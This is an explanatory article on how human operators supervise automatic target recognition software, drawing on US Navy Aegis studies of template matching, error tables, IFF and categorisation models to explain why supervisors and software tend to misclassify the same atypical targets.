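# Template matching and misclassification in human supervision of automatic target recognition

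## What does a person supervising automatic target recognition do?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes, such as tank, truck or fighter aircraft. Armed forces use it on camera and infrared images, radar and sonar. In *Automatic Target Recognition*, a study for the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, Dougherty (2005) traced the technology back to earlier devices that matched one image against another, which date from at least the early 1960s. In most uses, a person stands between the software and any weapon. This supervisor, or operator, monitors, confirms or overrides the software's classification, and may be an image analyst at a ground station, a pilot or a member of an air-defence crew.

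Specialists use the term "automatic target recognition" (ATR) loosely. In *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, Ratches (2011) kept "automatic" for systems that act alone, such as a missile seeker in the last phase of its flight. He used "aided target recognition" where the software marks up an image and a person decides how much to trust the marks and what to do about them. A textbook chapter, *Definitions and Performance Measures*, counts most ATR systems as aided in this broad sense. The software can be identical in both cases, and the difference is whether a person must confirm its result before anything happens.

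Armed forces want the software so they can search more imagery in less time. Dougherty's panel found that sensors could already collect far more imagery than analysts could look at, and Ratches cited measurements in which operators with the software found targets in about a tenth of the time people needed without it. Operators would otherwise have spent much of the saved time looking at the picture.

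### From sensor to decision

For example, a pickup truck with a machine gun under a tarpaulin might be parked beside a road, in view of a drone's infrared camera.

The first step is detection. A fast front-end routine picks out patches of the image that differ from their surroundings, and a slower second stage discards those that look like rocks, bushes or warm ground. The remaining patches go into a target report, which gives at least a position in the image, the matching position on a map, one or more class labels and a probability for each label. On the operator's screen, this usually appears as a box around the object. The operator can dismiss the box, ask for another look or, if the rest of the scene has been transmitted, search it for objects the software missed. Ratches described designs in which a drone with a narrow radio link transmits only the portions its software has selected,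 so no person ever sees an object that the software missed.

The person and the software may work from different data even when the target is the same truck. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives the example of software that receives 120 finely graded infrared frames a second while the person watches 30 coarser ones with graphics laid over them.

The software then classifies the object, moving from coarse categories to fine ones. In Ratches's examples from ground combat, it separates tracked from wheeled vehicles, then trucks from tanks, then an American M1 tank from a Soviet-designed T-72. It does this by comparing the object with templates, which are stored descriptions of how a class of objects looks or behaves. The descriptions a person carries in memory are also called templates. Each property compared is a cue, such as hull length or engine heat, or, for aircraft, speed, altitude,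 route or radio response. Dougherty's panel found that templates were the most common method in the radar software of 2005. Neural networks learn their distinctions from example images instead, but their developers also fix the list of classes in advance. The list never covers everything, though it may include a label for "other". If it includes "pickup truck" but has no entry for an armed one, the software can correctly label an armed truck as a pickup without alerting the operator to the gun.

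The label comes with a score, say 0.8 for "civilian pickup" against 0.2 for "armed pickup", and operators often see only the higher figure. Developers commonly compute such scores on the assumption that every class is equally common, so the score can differ greatly from the chance that the label is right. That chance also depends on the base rate, meaning how common each class is among the objects an operator meets. A score of 0.8 amounts to odds of 4 to 1 for a civilian truck. If nine in ten pickups in a convoy leaving an enemy depot carry guns, the odds become 4 to 9, and the chance that the truck is civilian falls to about 31%. Near a market town where 99 in 100 pickups are civilian, the same score means a chance above 99%. The operator may know which of these places the camera is pointed at, but the score reflects this only if someone has built that information into the software.

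Identification has two easily confused meanings. Engineers usually use it to mean naming an object's exact type, while for the person who must decide whether to shoot, it means establishing whose side the object is on. Knowing the type does not settle that question. *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists the T-72 as an ambiguous case because both NATO members and their opponents have operated it. In air and naval defence, the output at this step is normally an identity attached to a track, the record that a radar or combat system keeps of one moving object. The operator sees a symbol marked friendly, hostile or unknown, with speed and height beside it. The operator may be able to change the identity by hand, but has no picture of the aircraft to check it against.

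The next task after identifying a target is judging intent, which Ratches named among the hardest. Software can offer proxies for intent. One American programme treated a person on foot as "identified" once the system had established that he was carrying a large weapon and not timber or a farm tool. But armed people may be guards, allies or men surrendering, so somebody still has to judge intent from behaviour, location and any available intelligence. For the pickup, the supervisor has to ask why it is parked there and who has been near it.

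### Why silence does not prove hostility

Identification friend or foe (IFF) partly solves this problem for aircraft. An interrogator sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically answers with a valid code. Because the method depends on cooperation, it can positively identify friends but never enemies, as Asia Times noted.

A missing reply therefore has several possible explanations. The aircraft may be hostile. It may be a friendly aircraft whose transponder is broken, set to the wrong code, or turned off. Breaking Defense's *Just Like Top Gun* (2020) describes pilots who switch the transponder off to fly in radio silence. It may also be an airliner, which answers civil air-traffic queries but has no equipment for the military-only mode. The designers of Mode 5, the newer military system, clearly expected some friendly aircraft not to reply. *Mark XIIA Mode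 5 IFF*, a report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes a last query, sent just before a weapon is released, that seeks a reply even from a transponder in standby.

Breaking Defense quotes the resulting rule that a pilot needs both a "lack of friendly" and a "positive hostile" before firing. The "positive hostile" must come from a source other than IFF, such as radar, a visual sighting or the aircraft's behaviour, which again involves comparison with templates. A civilian pickup truck has no equipment that could answer a military query.

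### Approval and veto

The last step is engagement. If the operator does nothing, perhaps because they are still unsure when time runs out, a weapon that needs their approval will not fire, but one that engages automatically unless they veto it will.

Academic writers call the first arrangement "human in the loop" and the second "human on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches them roughly to two Pentagon categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces the 2023 definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which can select and engage targets with no further input, though operators can override it. The Department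 of Defense's 2012 rules allowed these weapons to defend manned bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for operators to approve each response, but barred them from selecting people as targets.

The category depends on more than the machine itself. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can run a whole mission while its operator only watches. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator in the field still makes the final decision to attack or abort.

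Contrary to a common belief, US policy does not require human approval for every shot (Horowitz, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*). The Department of Defense requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed definition. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carrying a Bloomberg report of June 2026, describes revised targeting doctrine under which AI is expected to start initiating actions that people now initiate, while people monitor. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The White House has ordered a review of the directive on autonomous weapons, so its categories may change.

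### Names for the errors

In this field, a category error is the assignment of an object to the wrong class. Two kinds concern the supervisor most. In a miss, a person or system mistakes a hostile object for a harmless one. In a false alarm, a person or system treats a friendly, civilian or otherwise harmless object as hostile, as when American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

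Engineers count such errors in a confusion table, which compares each object's true class with the class the software assigned. The numbers below are invented and describe 1,000 vehicles.

| True class | Assigned "hostile" | Assigned "harmless" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 (false alarms) | 855 | 900 |

The software classifies 945 of 1,000 vehicles correctly. It labels 135 vehicles hostile, but 45 of these are harmless, so an operator who trusts every such label would be wrong one time in three. Harmless vehicles are so much more common than hostile ones that a 5% error rate among them produces one false alarm for every two correct detections.

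The table also doesn't show which vehicles the software gets wrong. Suppose that ten of the hundred hostile vehicles are pickups with covered guns, and that eight of the ten misses come from this group. The software then misses 80% of these pickups and about 2% of the other hostile vehicles. Such a pickup is an atypical target, meaning that it belongs to one class but shares many cues with the usual members of another. Error that recurs on the same kind of object is called systematic misclassification, and a single accuracy figure cannot distinguish it from random error.

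Published error rates also need care because they depend heavily on which objects testers include and how they score them. In many ATR tests, a false alarm is any detection that matches no target on the testers' list, and *Definitions and Performance Measures* notes that each project must decide whether the civilian version of a military truck counts as a correct detection or a false alarm. Testers may also put objects into a "don't care" class that does not affect the score. In radar tests that Dougherty reported, software set to detect 90% of targets also labeled 90% of the non-target vehicles of similar size as targets. Those figures are two decades old and are weak evidence about current software, but a test without such vehicles would have missed the problem.

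Someone must also decide how much evidence is enough for a label. Dougherty illustrates this choice with the example of picking out boys from a mixed group by height alone. A threshold of 6 feet 1 inch includes 20% of the boys and 1% of the girls, while one low enough to include 99% of the boys also includes 90% of the girls. Lowering the threshold for "hostile" likewise reduces misses but adds false alarms. Dougherty writes that the user can set this balance in well-designed systems. Adjusting the threshold doesn't help much when a member of one class resembles another, as with a girl who is 6 feet 2 inches tall or an armed pickup that looks like a farmer's.

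### The supervisor as a second check

The case for adding a person assumes that the person's errors are independent of the software's. If the software misses 10 hostile vehicles in 100, and a supervisor checking its work independently overlooks one in ten of those, only one vehicle gets past both. Correlated error is the tendency of two judges, such as a person and a machine, to be wrong about the same objects. If the supervisor misses the same ten vehicles as the software, all ten get through, as they would without a supervisor.

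Correlation can arise because the person has only the system's information to rely on. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, divide the work of such a system into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage separately, so a person may formally make the decision using only information that machines have supplied and interpreted. They argue that someone who cannot evaluate that information independently may have no meaningful role despite being in the loop.

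A supervisor with good independent evidence may also fail to use it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation when available evidence contradicts it, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. Experimenters have observed both forms.

Neither explanation accounts for why the failures cluster on particular kinds of object. A supervisor with a clear view of the parked pickup, no great trust in the software and time to think might still see a farmer's truck, because that is what such trucks usually are. To explain why a person added to catch the software's errors would fail on the same unusual objects, we first need to understand how operators recognise objects.

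## Do operators recognise targets by matching them to templates?

Operators appear to match targets to templates most of the time, but nearly all the direct evidence comes from one job, identifying aircraft from a US Navy warship. The Navy sponsored research on that job after two disasters in the 1980s, in which the crew of USS Stark failed to recognise an attacker and the crew of USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. The researchers studied people who worked in the combat information centre, the room where the crew monitors what the ship's sensors detect, on ships with Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles.

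This job is convenient to study because the operators work from a list of values rather than a picture, so an experimenter can record which values they looked at and in what order. An image analyst looking at a parked truck presumably also compares it with remembered trucks, but nobody can record those comparisons as precisely. The Navy findings therefore apply to camera and infrared images only by analogy.

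### What Aegis crews recalled

For *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993) interviewed 31 experienced Aegis personnel. They used the Critical Decision method, a semi-structured interview in which someone talks through a real incident while the interviewer asks what they noticed and how they decided. The interviews yielded 14 incidents containing 183 decisions. The crew was working out what was going on (situation assessment) in 103 of these decisions and choosing what to do in the other 80.

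The operators made all 103 assessments by feature matching or by story building. In feature matching, a person recognises the present situation as similar to one they have met before. For example, if an aircraft takes off from a civilian airport, joins a published air route and levels off at 30,000 feet, the officer takes it to be an airliner without considering other possibilities.

Story building is slower, and people use it when information is missing or seems contradictory. If the same aircraft leaves the route, descends towards the ship and ignores the radio, the officer needs a story that connects these events. Perhaps the crew has an emergency, or an attacker has been using the air route as cover. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, trace the idea to research on jurors, who arrange trial evidence into a story and then choose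 the verdict that matches it. Jurors accept a story more readily when it covers more of the evidence, is coherent and has no serious competitor.

Hutchins and colleagues report that analysts attributed about 87% of the 103 assessments to feature matching and 13% to story building, or roughly 90 assessments against 13. The split is also cited as 87% and 12% of "information transactions". The difference between 12% and 13% may be only rounding, since 13 out of 103 is 12.6%. The difference in unit matters more, because these percentages count whole assessments that analysts picked out of an interview, and a single assessment may draw on a dozen pieces of information.

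Feature matching is the first stage of recognition-primed decision making, the psychologist Gary Klein's theory of how experienced people decide under pressure. In this theory, recognising a situation brings to mind sensible goals, cues worth watching, what should happen next, and an action that worked before. In the simplest case, the person takes that action. In a harder case, they first imagine carrying it out and look for problems. If they find one, they adjust the plan or go on to the next most typical response. They do not follow classical decision theory's recommendation to list options and score each one.

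The interviews fit this account. Kaempf and colleagues found that recognition produced 95% of the courses of action, and that operators compared several options in only 5% of the decisions about what to do, or about four of the 80. But according to Hutchins and colleagues, only 20 of these 80 decisions were meant to be the final response. Another 24 put the ship in a better tactical position, 22 managed resources and 14 sought more information. A crew that identified an aircraft quickly might therefore still have had time to discover a mistake.

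The percentages are less precise than they look. The 183 decisions came from only 14 incidents, an average of 13 per incident, so one unusual incident could shift the totals noticeably. Recognition can also take less than a second and leave little to report, so an officer recalling it later may give reasons that played no part at the time. The coding recorded how the operators reached each assessment but not whether it was right, so we cannot work out from the 87% how often matching fails or on which aircraft.

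### Which cues operators use

A later series of Navy studies examined the matching itself. Liebhaber and Feher summarise the series in *Air Threat Assessment*. It began with interviews and task analysis and went on to experiments and a computer model. The participants were Navy personnel who had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence roles on Aegis ships. They used the data available about an aircraft to judge how much of a threat it posed.

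The researchers identified 18 cues, though participants typically used between 6 and 13 of them on any one aircraft. Six mattered most. In order of weight, they were:

1. the country the aircraft probably came from
2. its IFF reply, if any
3. any intelligence report
4. its altitude
5. how close it was to a commercial air route
6. its radar emissions, which indicate what kind of radar it carries

Participants seemed to consider these cues in groups, starting with origin and IFF, then intelligence, altitude and air route, and then radar emissions. Speed, course, range, recent manoeuvres and whether the aircraft carried weapons ranked lower.

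The researchers calculated each cue's weight from how often and how early participants consulted it. The weight therefore measures habit, and a cue can rank high without reliably distinguishing hostile aircraft from harmless ones. The ranking also varied between studies. *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense* (Ozkan, Rowe and colleagues, 2005) describes an earlier report from the same line of research that had 22 factors and placed course, speed and distance among the most important. The exact order is probably less reliable than the general finding that a few cues dominate.

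Participants consulted different cues depending mainly on what they already thought the aircraft was. The cues they used for an aircraft they believed was an airliner only partly overlapped with those they used for one they believed was a tactical military aircraft. Liebhaber and Feher call each set of cues a template, which also includes a range of expected values for each cue and a baseline threat rating for that type of aircraft.

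They give only examples of the ranges. In one, the operator compares an observed altitude of 10,000 feet with an expected range that has a limit of 20,000 feet. Hutchins and colleagues report that aircraft typically fly between 2,000 and 40,000 feet. Operators generally do not regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat, and they are more suspicious of one below 10,000 feet. Many hostile and harmless aircraft fly between those two altitudes, where altitude does little to distinguish them. Speed, country of origin and radar type also overlap between the two groups. The ranges can therefore separate typical airliners from typical attackers, but an attacker whose values fall within the overlap breaks no expectation.

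### What happens when the data conflict

Liebhaber and Feher turned these findings into a step-by-step model. It starts with a template, such as "airliner", and checks the six main cues against their expected ranges. If all six are in range, it stops. A value out of range lowers the template's fit by that cue's weight, and the model moves on to the remaining cues. Each value in range raises the fit again. The model stops when the fit is back at 100% or no cues are left.

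Suppose an aircraft matches an airliner on the first five checks but emits a military radar signal. If radar emissions are worth 9 points (the numbers are invented), the fit drops to 91%. The operator then checks its speed, which is normal for an airliner and adds 5 points, and its course, which follows the air route and adds 4. The fit is back at 100% and the operator stops checking, although nobody has explained why an airliner would emit a military signal.

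The model also has a separate threat rating, from 1 to 7, which the military signal would still raise. Each cue value changes this rating according to how dangerous experienced participants considered it. In coastal waters, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8. Participants often changed their rating when just one of the six main cues did not fit, and they paid more attention to such single cues than to the overall pattern.

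This process can lead operators to underrate hostile aircraft and overrate harmless ones. Aircraft that were closer to what operators expected received lower threat ratings. A hostile aircraft that fits expectations on the first six cues gets a low rating, and in the model operators do not check its course or look for weapons. An airliner with one unexpected value on an important cue gets a higher rating, even if everything else about it is ordinary.

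When data conflicted with the template participants already had, they fitted the data into it. The studies found no evidence that they switched templates. In about 36% of these cases participants gave a reason, either attributing the odd value to some other cause or guessing at the pilot's intentions. An operator might decide that a low airliner is coming in to land, or that a fighter flying towards the ship only means to harass it. In the other 64% or so, participants gave no reason.

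These reasons resemble story building on a small scale. In the interviews, operators built stories when recognition failed, and this may sometimes have led them to a better answer. In the threat-assessment studies, the explanations kept the first answer in place. The outcome probably depends on whether the operator is still trying to identify the aircraft or has already decided and is only explaining a detail that doesn't fit. Ozkan and colleagues report that research on the Vincennes shooting identified a bias towards keeping an initial threat assessment through a whole scenario regardless of new information, which points to the second possibility.

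Still, the lack of evidence that participants switched templates does not show that they didn't. Liebhaber and Feher inferred the templates from the cues participants chose and did not study how templates form or what activates them. The airliner and military cue sets overlapped, so an operator who switched templates halfway through might have consulted nearly the same cues, and the record of their choices would hardly show the change.

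### Could operators simply be adding up the evidence?

A simpler explanation is that operators have no templates and just add up the points for and against a threat. Liebhaber and Feher reject it because participants who examined more cues did not give higher threat ratings. This argument works only if most cues raise the rating. In their model, some cue values raise it and others lower it, so an operator could examine a dozen cues, add them up correctly and end with a rating close to the initial one.

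A better test would vary the evidence and hold the number of cues constant. Baranski and Petrusic (2010) did this in *Aggregating conclusive and inconclusive information*. Participants in their naval simulation examined ten pieces of information about each of 36 targets, with varying numbers of hostile, peaceful and inconclusive pieces. They developed three models of how people combine such evidence. A direct test of templates would also have to keep those counts fixed and change which cues appeared together. Someone who adds up evidence would rate familiar and unfamiliar combinations the same, while someone who matches patterns would rate them differently.

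Adding up factors can also produce behaviour that looks much like expectation. Ozkan and colleagues built a simulated air-defence crew that classifies each aircraft by comparing a weighted sum of six factors with a set of thresholds. Those thresholds, which they based on expert advice and naval practice, fall as the general threat level rises. The same aircraft, with a score of 480, is neutral at the lowest threat level, "suspect" at the middle one and hostile at the highest. An observer might conclude that the crew had switched from an airliner template to an attacker template, when it had only lowered its thresholds.

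Liebhaber and Feher compared their model's threat ratings with those of 17 experienced participants and found a correlation of 0.708, with a p-value of 0.022. These figures imply about ten data points, presumably one per aircraft. With so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.93. The model was also not tested on new data, since the ratings came from the same experiment in the report that had supplied the ranking of cues. The result shows that a template model can roughly reproduce experts' ratings. A weighted sum might do as well, but the comparison did not include one.

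The evidence for templates is therefore stronger on what information operators check than on how they combine it. Operators who think they are looking at an airliner check different things from those who think it is a fighter, and a model that simply adds up the cues does not explain this difference.

### Atypical and rare objects

None of the Navy studies reports separate error rates for typical and atypical aircraft, so we have to take that comparison from a laboratory task with civilians and ordinary photographs. In *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) tried to label images cheaply by showing online workers a stream of pictures, each for a tenth of a second, and asking them to press a key whenever they saw a particular thing. Because people react late at that speed, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate which picture each key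 press was for.

The main test used 10,000 images and three targets: a dog, a person riding a motorcycle, and people eating breakfast. Each target appeared in 500 of the images. The table compares the share of targets that five fast workers collectively found with the share found by three workers who went at their own pace.

| Target | Five workers, 0.1 seconds per image | Three workers, own pace | Average time at own pace |
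|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 94% | 99% | 1.5 seconds |
| Person riding a motorcycle | 83% | 99% | 1.7 seconds |
| People eating breakfast | 74% | 89% | 1.9 seconds |

Atypical members of their class made up 72% of the targets that the fast workers missed. The researchers warn that a collection of dog pictures built this way would include plenty of labradors and dalmatians but few otterhounds. Workers missed fewer of the atypical images when the researchers slowed the stream down.

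One would expect this pattern if people compare a brief glimpse with a stored description of the usual dog. But the 72% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all the targets were atypical, which Krishna and colleagues do not report. If half were, an atypical target was about 2.6 times as likely to be missed as a typical one, and if only a fifth were, it was about ten times as likely. If 72% of all the targets were atypical, operators missed atypical and typical targets at the same rate.

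The result is also partly circular. The typicality scores came from an earlier brain-imaging study and reflected how quickly people recognise each kind of object. An image counted as atypical because people are slow to recognise it, so it is not surprising that they miss it when they have only a tenth of a second. The experiment does show that people miss particular kinds of object rather than missing objects at random, but it doesn't explain why those kinds take longer to recognise.

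Two of its less prominent results may matter more for a supervisor. The breakfast pictures were the hardest, and the workers did not all miss the same ones. Some responded to bowls of cereal and others to eggs, as if they had different breakfasts in mind. Adding workers therefore helped. With ten workers, the fast method found 96% of the targets, as many as the slower method found across all three kinds of picture. A second observer is much more useful when their idea of the class differs from the first observer's than when both learned it from the same examples.

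The researchers also reversed the task and asked workers to press the key when a picture did *not* contain a dog. At a tenth of a second per image, the share of correct detections fell from 94% to 31%, and it reached 90% only when the stream slowed to half a second per image. People have to search the whole picture to see that something is missing. An operator who needs to notice that an "airliner" lacks something airliners normally have may have similar difficulty, although a list of values on a screen is easier to search than a photograph.

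Rarity is a separate problem from atypicality. Visual search researchers describe a low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a target more often when it seldom appears, even if it looks typical of its class. A crew that sees hundreds of airliners for every attacker works under these conditions. Operators could miss an armed pickup disguised as a farmer's truck both because it is rare and because it looks like something else.

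The image-labelling study cannot measure the low-prevalence effect because each target made up 5% of the images throughout the main test. In a preliminary test with coloured dots, Krishna and colleagues varied the share of targets from 5% to 95% and found the reverse effect. At the fastest speed, workers began to miss many more targets once targets exceeded 35% of the stream. This was probably because people needed nearly 0.4 seconds to respond to a target, so they could not press the key fast enough when targets came close together. An operator watching a few slow-moving tracks does not have that problem.

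Airport security screeners learn to recognise weapons from a limited set of X-ray images. They might learn what knives look like in general, or they might learn only those particular knives and do badly on a new one. To find out which, an experimenter has to train people on some members of a class and test them on others. Krishna and colleagues did not need to do this, because everyone already knows what a dog looks like. The Navy researchers did not control their participants' earlier experience, so they could not say which aircraft had shaped the templates.

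### Is fast matching what makes experts good?

Many researchers who study experienced people at work think expertise consists of recognising a situation at once, and that beginners analyse slowly because they have no familiar situations to recognise. This is nearly the opposite of the view so far, in which matching has looked mainly like a source of error.

Hutchins and colleagues argue that classical analysis does not suit air defence. It requires someone to list the options, choose and weight the criteria, score every option on each criterion and add up the results. A crew with several unidentified aircraft and a few minutes to act cannot do that, and would struggle to assign sensible weights even with more time. Experienced officers can instead use their knowledge to recognise what kind of problem they have, then spend the remaining time checking whether the obvious response would work.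 The researchers conclude that support for these officers should follow the way they already think.

The argument about time is convincing, and the argument about accuracy probably is too in most cases, because most aircraft are typical. In an invented example, 990 of 1,000 aircraft are typical and 10 are not. A crew that matches quickly identifies 98% of the typical aircraft correctly but only 40% of the atypical ones. A slower crew gets 95% of both right. The fast crew makes about 26 errors in total and the slow crew about 50, so the fast crew is better overall. But it gets six of the ten atypical aircraft wrong, while the slow crew would probably get at most one wrong. The total number of errors is therefore the wrong measure if an enemy can choose to look atypical, or if the atypical aircraft are the ones carrying passengers over a war zone.

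The two views therefore agree about most aircraft but differ on what an expert does when something does not fit. In recognition-primed decision making, a recognised situation comes with expectations, and a broken expectation should prompt the expert to look again. If this happens reliably, it guards against wrong matches. The threat-assessment studies suggest that it often does not happen, because participants noticed the odd value and raised their threat rating but kept their template. But Liebhaber and Feher do not report how often keeping the template was a mistake. Airliners sometimes fly low for innocent reasons, and an operator who abandoned the right answer at every odd reading would do worse.

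Experience alone did not prevent errors. Hutchins and colleagues describe a test in which six pairs of naval officers, acting as commanding officer and tactical action officer, worked through four simulated scenarios of about 25 minutes each. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, and each had 11 to 14 aircraft or ships of interest. The teams made an average of 14 tactically significant errors and took only half the actions their rules of engagement required.

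Most of these errors were omissions, such as failing to issue a warning or to defend the ship against an aircraft that had come within range. The researchers blame limited attention and memory, since the officers were following many contacts at once and lost track of which ones they had already warned. This explains much of what went wrong better than template matching does. A few errors do look like template matching. In one example, officers judged an aircraft harmless because it had passed its closest point to the ship and was moving away. Aircraft flying away usually are harmless, but this one could still hit the ship with a missile. No team in this test used a slower method, so the results cannot show whether relying on recognition improved or worsened the officers' performance.

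Simulations of this kind are also limited because their designers decide what is ambiguous. If a scenario is full of borderline aircraft, the officers soon learn to expect them, unlike a crew in its fourth quiet month at sea. The officers also know that nobody will die. Both differences could make them more willing to reconsider in the laboratory than at sea, although with nothing at stake they might instead settle for the first plausible answer.

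Experiments with newly taught categories avoid some of these problems. In two experiments, Bryant (2009) had subjects learn to classify simulated targets as friend or foe from uncertain cues, to test whether people use quick rules or fuller analysis. With this method the experimenter knows every example a subject has seen and can control how reliable each cue is, neither of which is possible with a serving officer. But the subjects have not watched airliners fly the same route for years, so these experiments cannot show whether that experience makes an officer quicker to notice an unusual aircraft or slower to believe that it is unusual.

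## Why does matching to templates repeat the same mistakes?

Psychologists have taught people new categories in experiments and used the results to build mathematical models of how people sort objects into classes. These models explain why an operator who looks again at an unusual object tends to repeat a wrong answer, and much of the math also applies to target-recognition software.

### What people store

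Theories of categorisation differ on what people remember about a class. In a strict template theory, people keep one fixed pattern for each class and check a new object against it. In a prototype theory, they average the members they have met, so the stored "airliner" may not match any real airliner. In an exemplar theory, they keep the individual examples and compare a new object with all of them. The Navy studies do not show which theory best describes the operators, since an expected range of altitudes could come from an average or from memories of many separate flights.

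People often classify the average member of a class well even when they have never seen it. Although this seems to support prototypes, Nosofsky and Johansen explain it with stored examples alone. The average member resembles many stored examples at once, while any one example may closely resemble only itself. They add that the similarity between two objects depends on which cues a person attends to and how finely that person distinguishes between values. Two operators with the same data can therefore disagree about what an object resembles.

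### The similarity rule

Nosofsky turned this idea into a formula in 1986. His theory, which *The generalized context model* (2012) summarises, assumes that people store individual examples and classify a new object by its similarity to them. The calculation has three steps:

- distance: d = sum of w·|x − y| over the cues
- similarity: s = exp(−c·d)
- choice: P(hostile) = b·S(hostile) / [b·S(hostile) + (1 − b)·S(harmless)]

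In the first step, x is the new object's value on a cue, y is the stored example's value, and w is the weight the person gives that cue. The weights add up to 1, so giving more attention to one cue leaves less for the others. The second step turns distance into similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls quickly as distance grows, at a rate set by the constant c, called sensitivity. In the third step, S is the total similarity to all the stored examples of a class, and b is a bias towards answering "hostile", which can reflect how common hostile objects are or how serious a mistake would be. The textbook page *Categorization* notes that the bias cancels out when b is 0.5.

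In an invented example, a base flies its own drones and also watches for attackers. A hostile drone approaches that matches "our returning drone" on size, speed, altitude and route, but matches "attack drone" only on its radio control signal. For simplicity, the operator stores one example of each class, and each cue counts as 0 if it matches and 1 if it doesn't.

With equal weights of 0.2, the drone is 0.2 away from "returning drone", with one mismatch, and 0.8 away from "attack drone", with four. If c is 5, the similarities are exp(−1), or 0.368, and exp(−4), or 0.018. The probability that the operator answers "hostile" is 0.018 divided by their sum, 0.386, or about 5%.

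Now the operator also has a 9:1 bias towards "harmless", because nine in ten approaching drones belong to the base. Multiplying the two similarities by 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the probability to about 0.5%.

Another operator gives the radio signal a weight of 0.6 and the other four cues 0.1 each. The drone is now 0.6 from "returning drone" and 0.4 from "attack drone", so its similarity is 0.050 to the first and 0.135 to the second.

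| Weights | Distance to "returning drone" | Distance to "attack drone" | P(hostile), no bias | P(hostile), 9:1 bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on every cue | 0.2 | 0.8 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 0.6 on radio signal, 0.1 on the rest | 0.6 | 0.4 | 73% | 23% |

Both operators had the same data. Even the better weights do not overcome the bias. The second operator would have to give the radio signal a weight of about 0.72 to be as likely to answer "hostile" as "harmless". If 99 in 100 drones belonged to the base and the operator's bias matched that proportion, the weight would have to be 0.96, and the operator would be ignoring nearly everything else. All these percentages predict the operator's answer, not the chance that the drone is hostile.

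### Why experience may not correct the weights

Kruschke's computer model ALCOVE extends Nosofsky's theory to show how people might learn which cues are relevant to a task and how strongly to associate each example with a class. The model learns from its errors, giving more weight to cues that would have reduced them.

An operator who sees only typical drones makes almost no errors to learn from. A typical returning drone is at distance 0 from its own class. It differs from an attack drone on all five cues, so it is at distance 1 from that class for any weights that add up to 1. With c at 5 and no bias, an operator who weights the cues equally and one who favours the radio signal both classify typical drones correctly 99.3% of the time. Years of successful practice could therefore leave bad weights in place, and nobody would notice them until a drone arrived with mixed cues.

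An operator who has met one such drone before may do better the next time, but how much better depends on what memory stores. *Introduction to Categorization Models*, a course text, lists better handling of exceptions among the predictions of exemplar theories, in which memory keeps every example. Suppose the operator with equal weights remembers 90 returning drones and ten attackers, one of which used exactly this disguise. If memory keeps every example, the chance of answering "hostile" to the next one rises from 0.5% to 3.4%. This calculation needs no separate bias because the 90 harmless examples already outweigh the ten hostile ones. If memory keeps only an average for each class, the one disguised attacker barely shifts the average, and with the 9:1 bias the chance rises only to 0.8%. Under either theory, the operator would still nearly always let the drone through.

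### Why a second look does not help

A second look helps when the first answer was wrong by chance. Nosofsky (1988) accepts that the impression an object produces varies from one look to the next and that a better model would represent the object as a spread of points. Judged similarity then depends on both the random variation in the impression and the rule that turns distance into similarity. On a second look, the operator gets a new impression but applies the same rule with the same weights.

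If each look at the disguised drone is an independent draw with a 5% chance of "hostile", an operator who takes three looks and goes with the majority will answer "hostile" only about 0.7% of the time. The extra looks make the operator less likely to be correct by luck. Greater sensitivity has a similar effect. If the operator distinguishes values more finely, so that c doubles to 10, the chance of "hostile" with equal weights falls from 5% to about 0.2%. Under those weights the drone is closer to "returning drone", so a more careful comparison makes that wrong answer more likely.

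An operator who needs only one "hostile" impression in three looks would do better, with a 14% chance of catching the drone, but would also raise more false alarms on ordinary drones. A second look helps much more if the operator weights the cues differently or adds a new one, such as whether any of the base's drones is due back. The Navy operators who noticed a value that did not fit usually did neither and kept their first identification.

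### Template libraries in software

Engineers built the same comparison into early recognition software, mostly for synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes gathered along a flight path into a picture of the ground. Verbout, Irving and Hanes (1993), in *Improving a Template-Based Classifier in a SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, describe a classifier from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory with a library of reference images, each showing a target from a different direction. The software picks the reference whose viewing direction is closest to that of the new image and lays it over that image. It multiplies the brightness values of each pair of overlapping pixels, adds the products and scales the sum so that a perfect match scores 1. It repeats this with small shifts in position, keeps the best score and reports a target if that score reaches a preset threshold.

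The classifier did badly on some targets even though its library covered every viewing direction. A radar image also depends on the aircraft's direction of flight, which the designers had left out. Verbout and colleagues show three simulated images of an M48 tank that share a viewing direction but look very different because the direction of flight changes. An image of a tank could therefore score low against the correct reference, and the software would report no target. Running the comparison again would give the same low score. Adding references for the missing flight directions would have increased the library's storage about tenfold, so Verbout and colleagues proposed storing three-dimensional models and calculating the right image for each flight direction.

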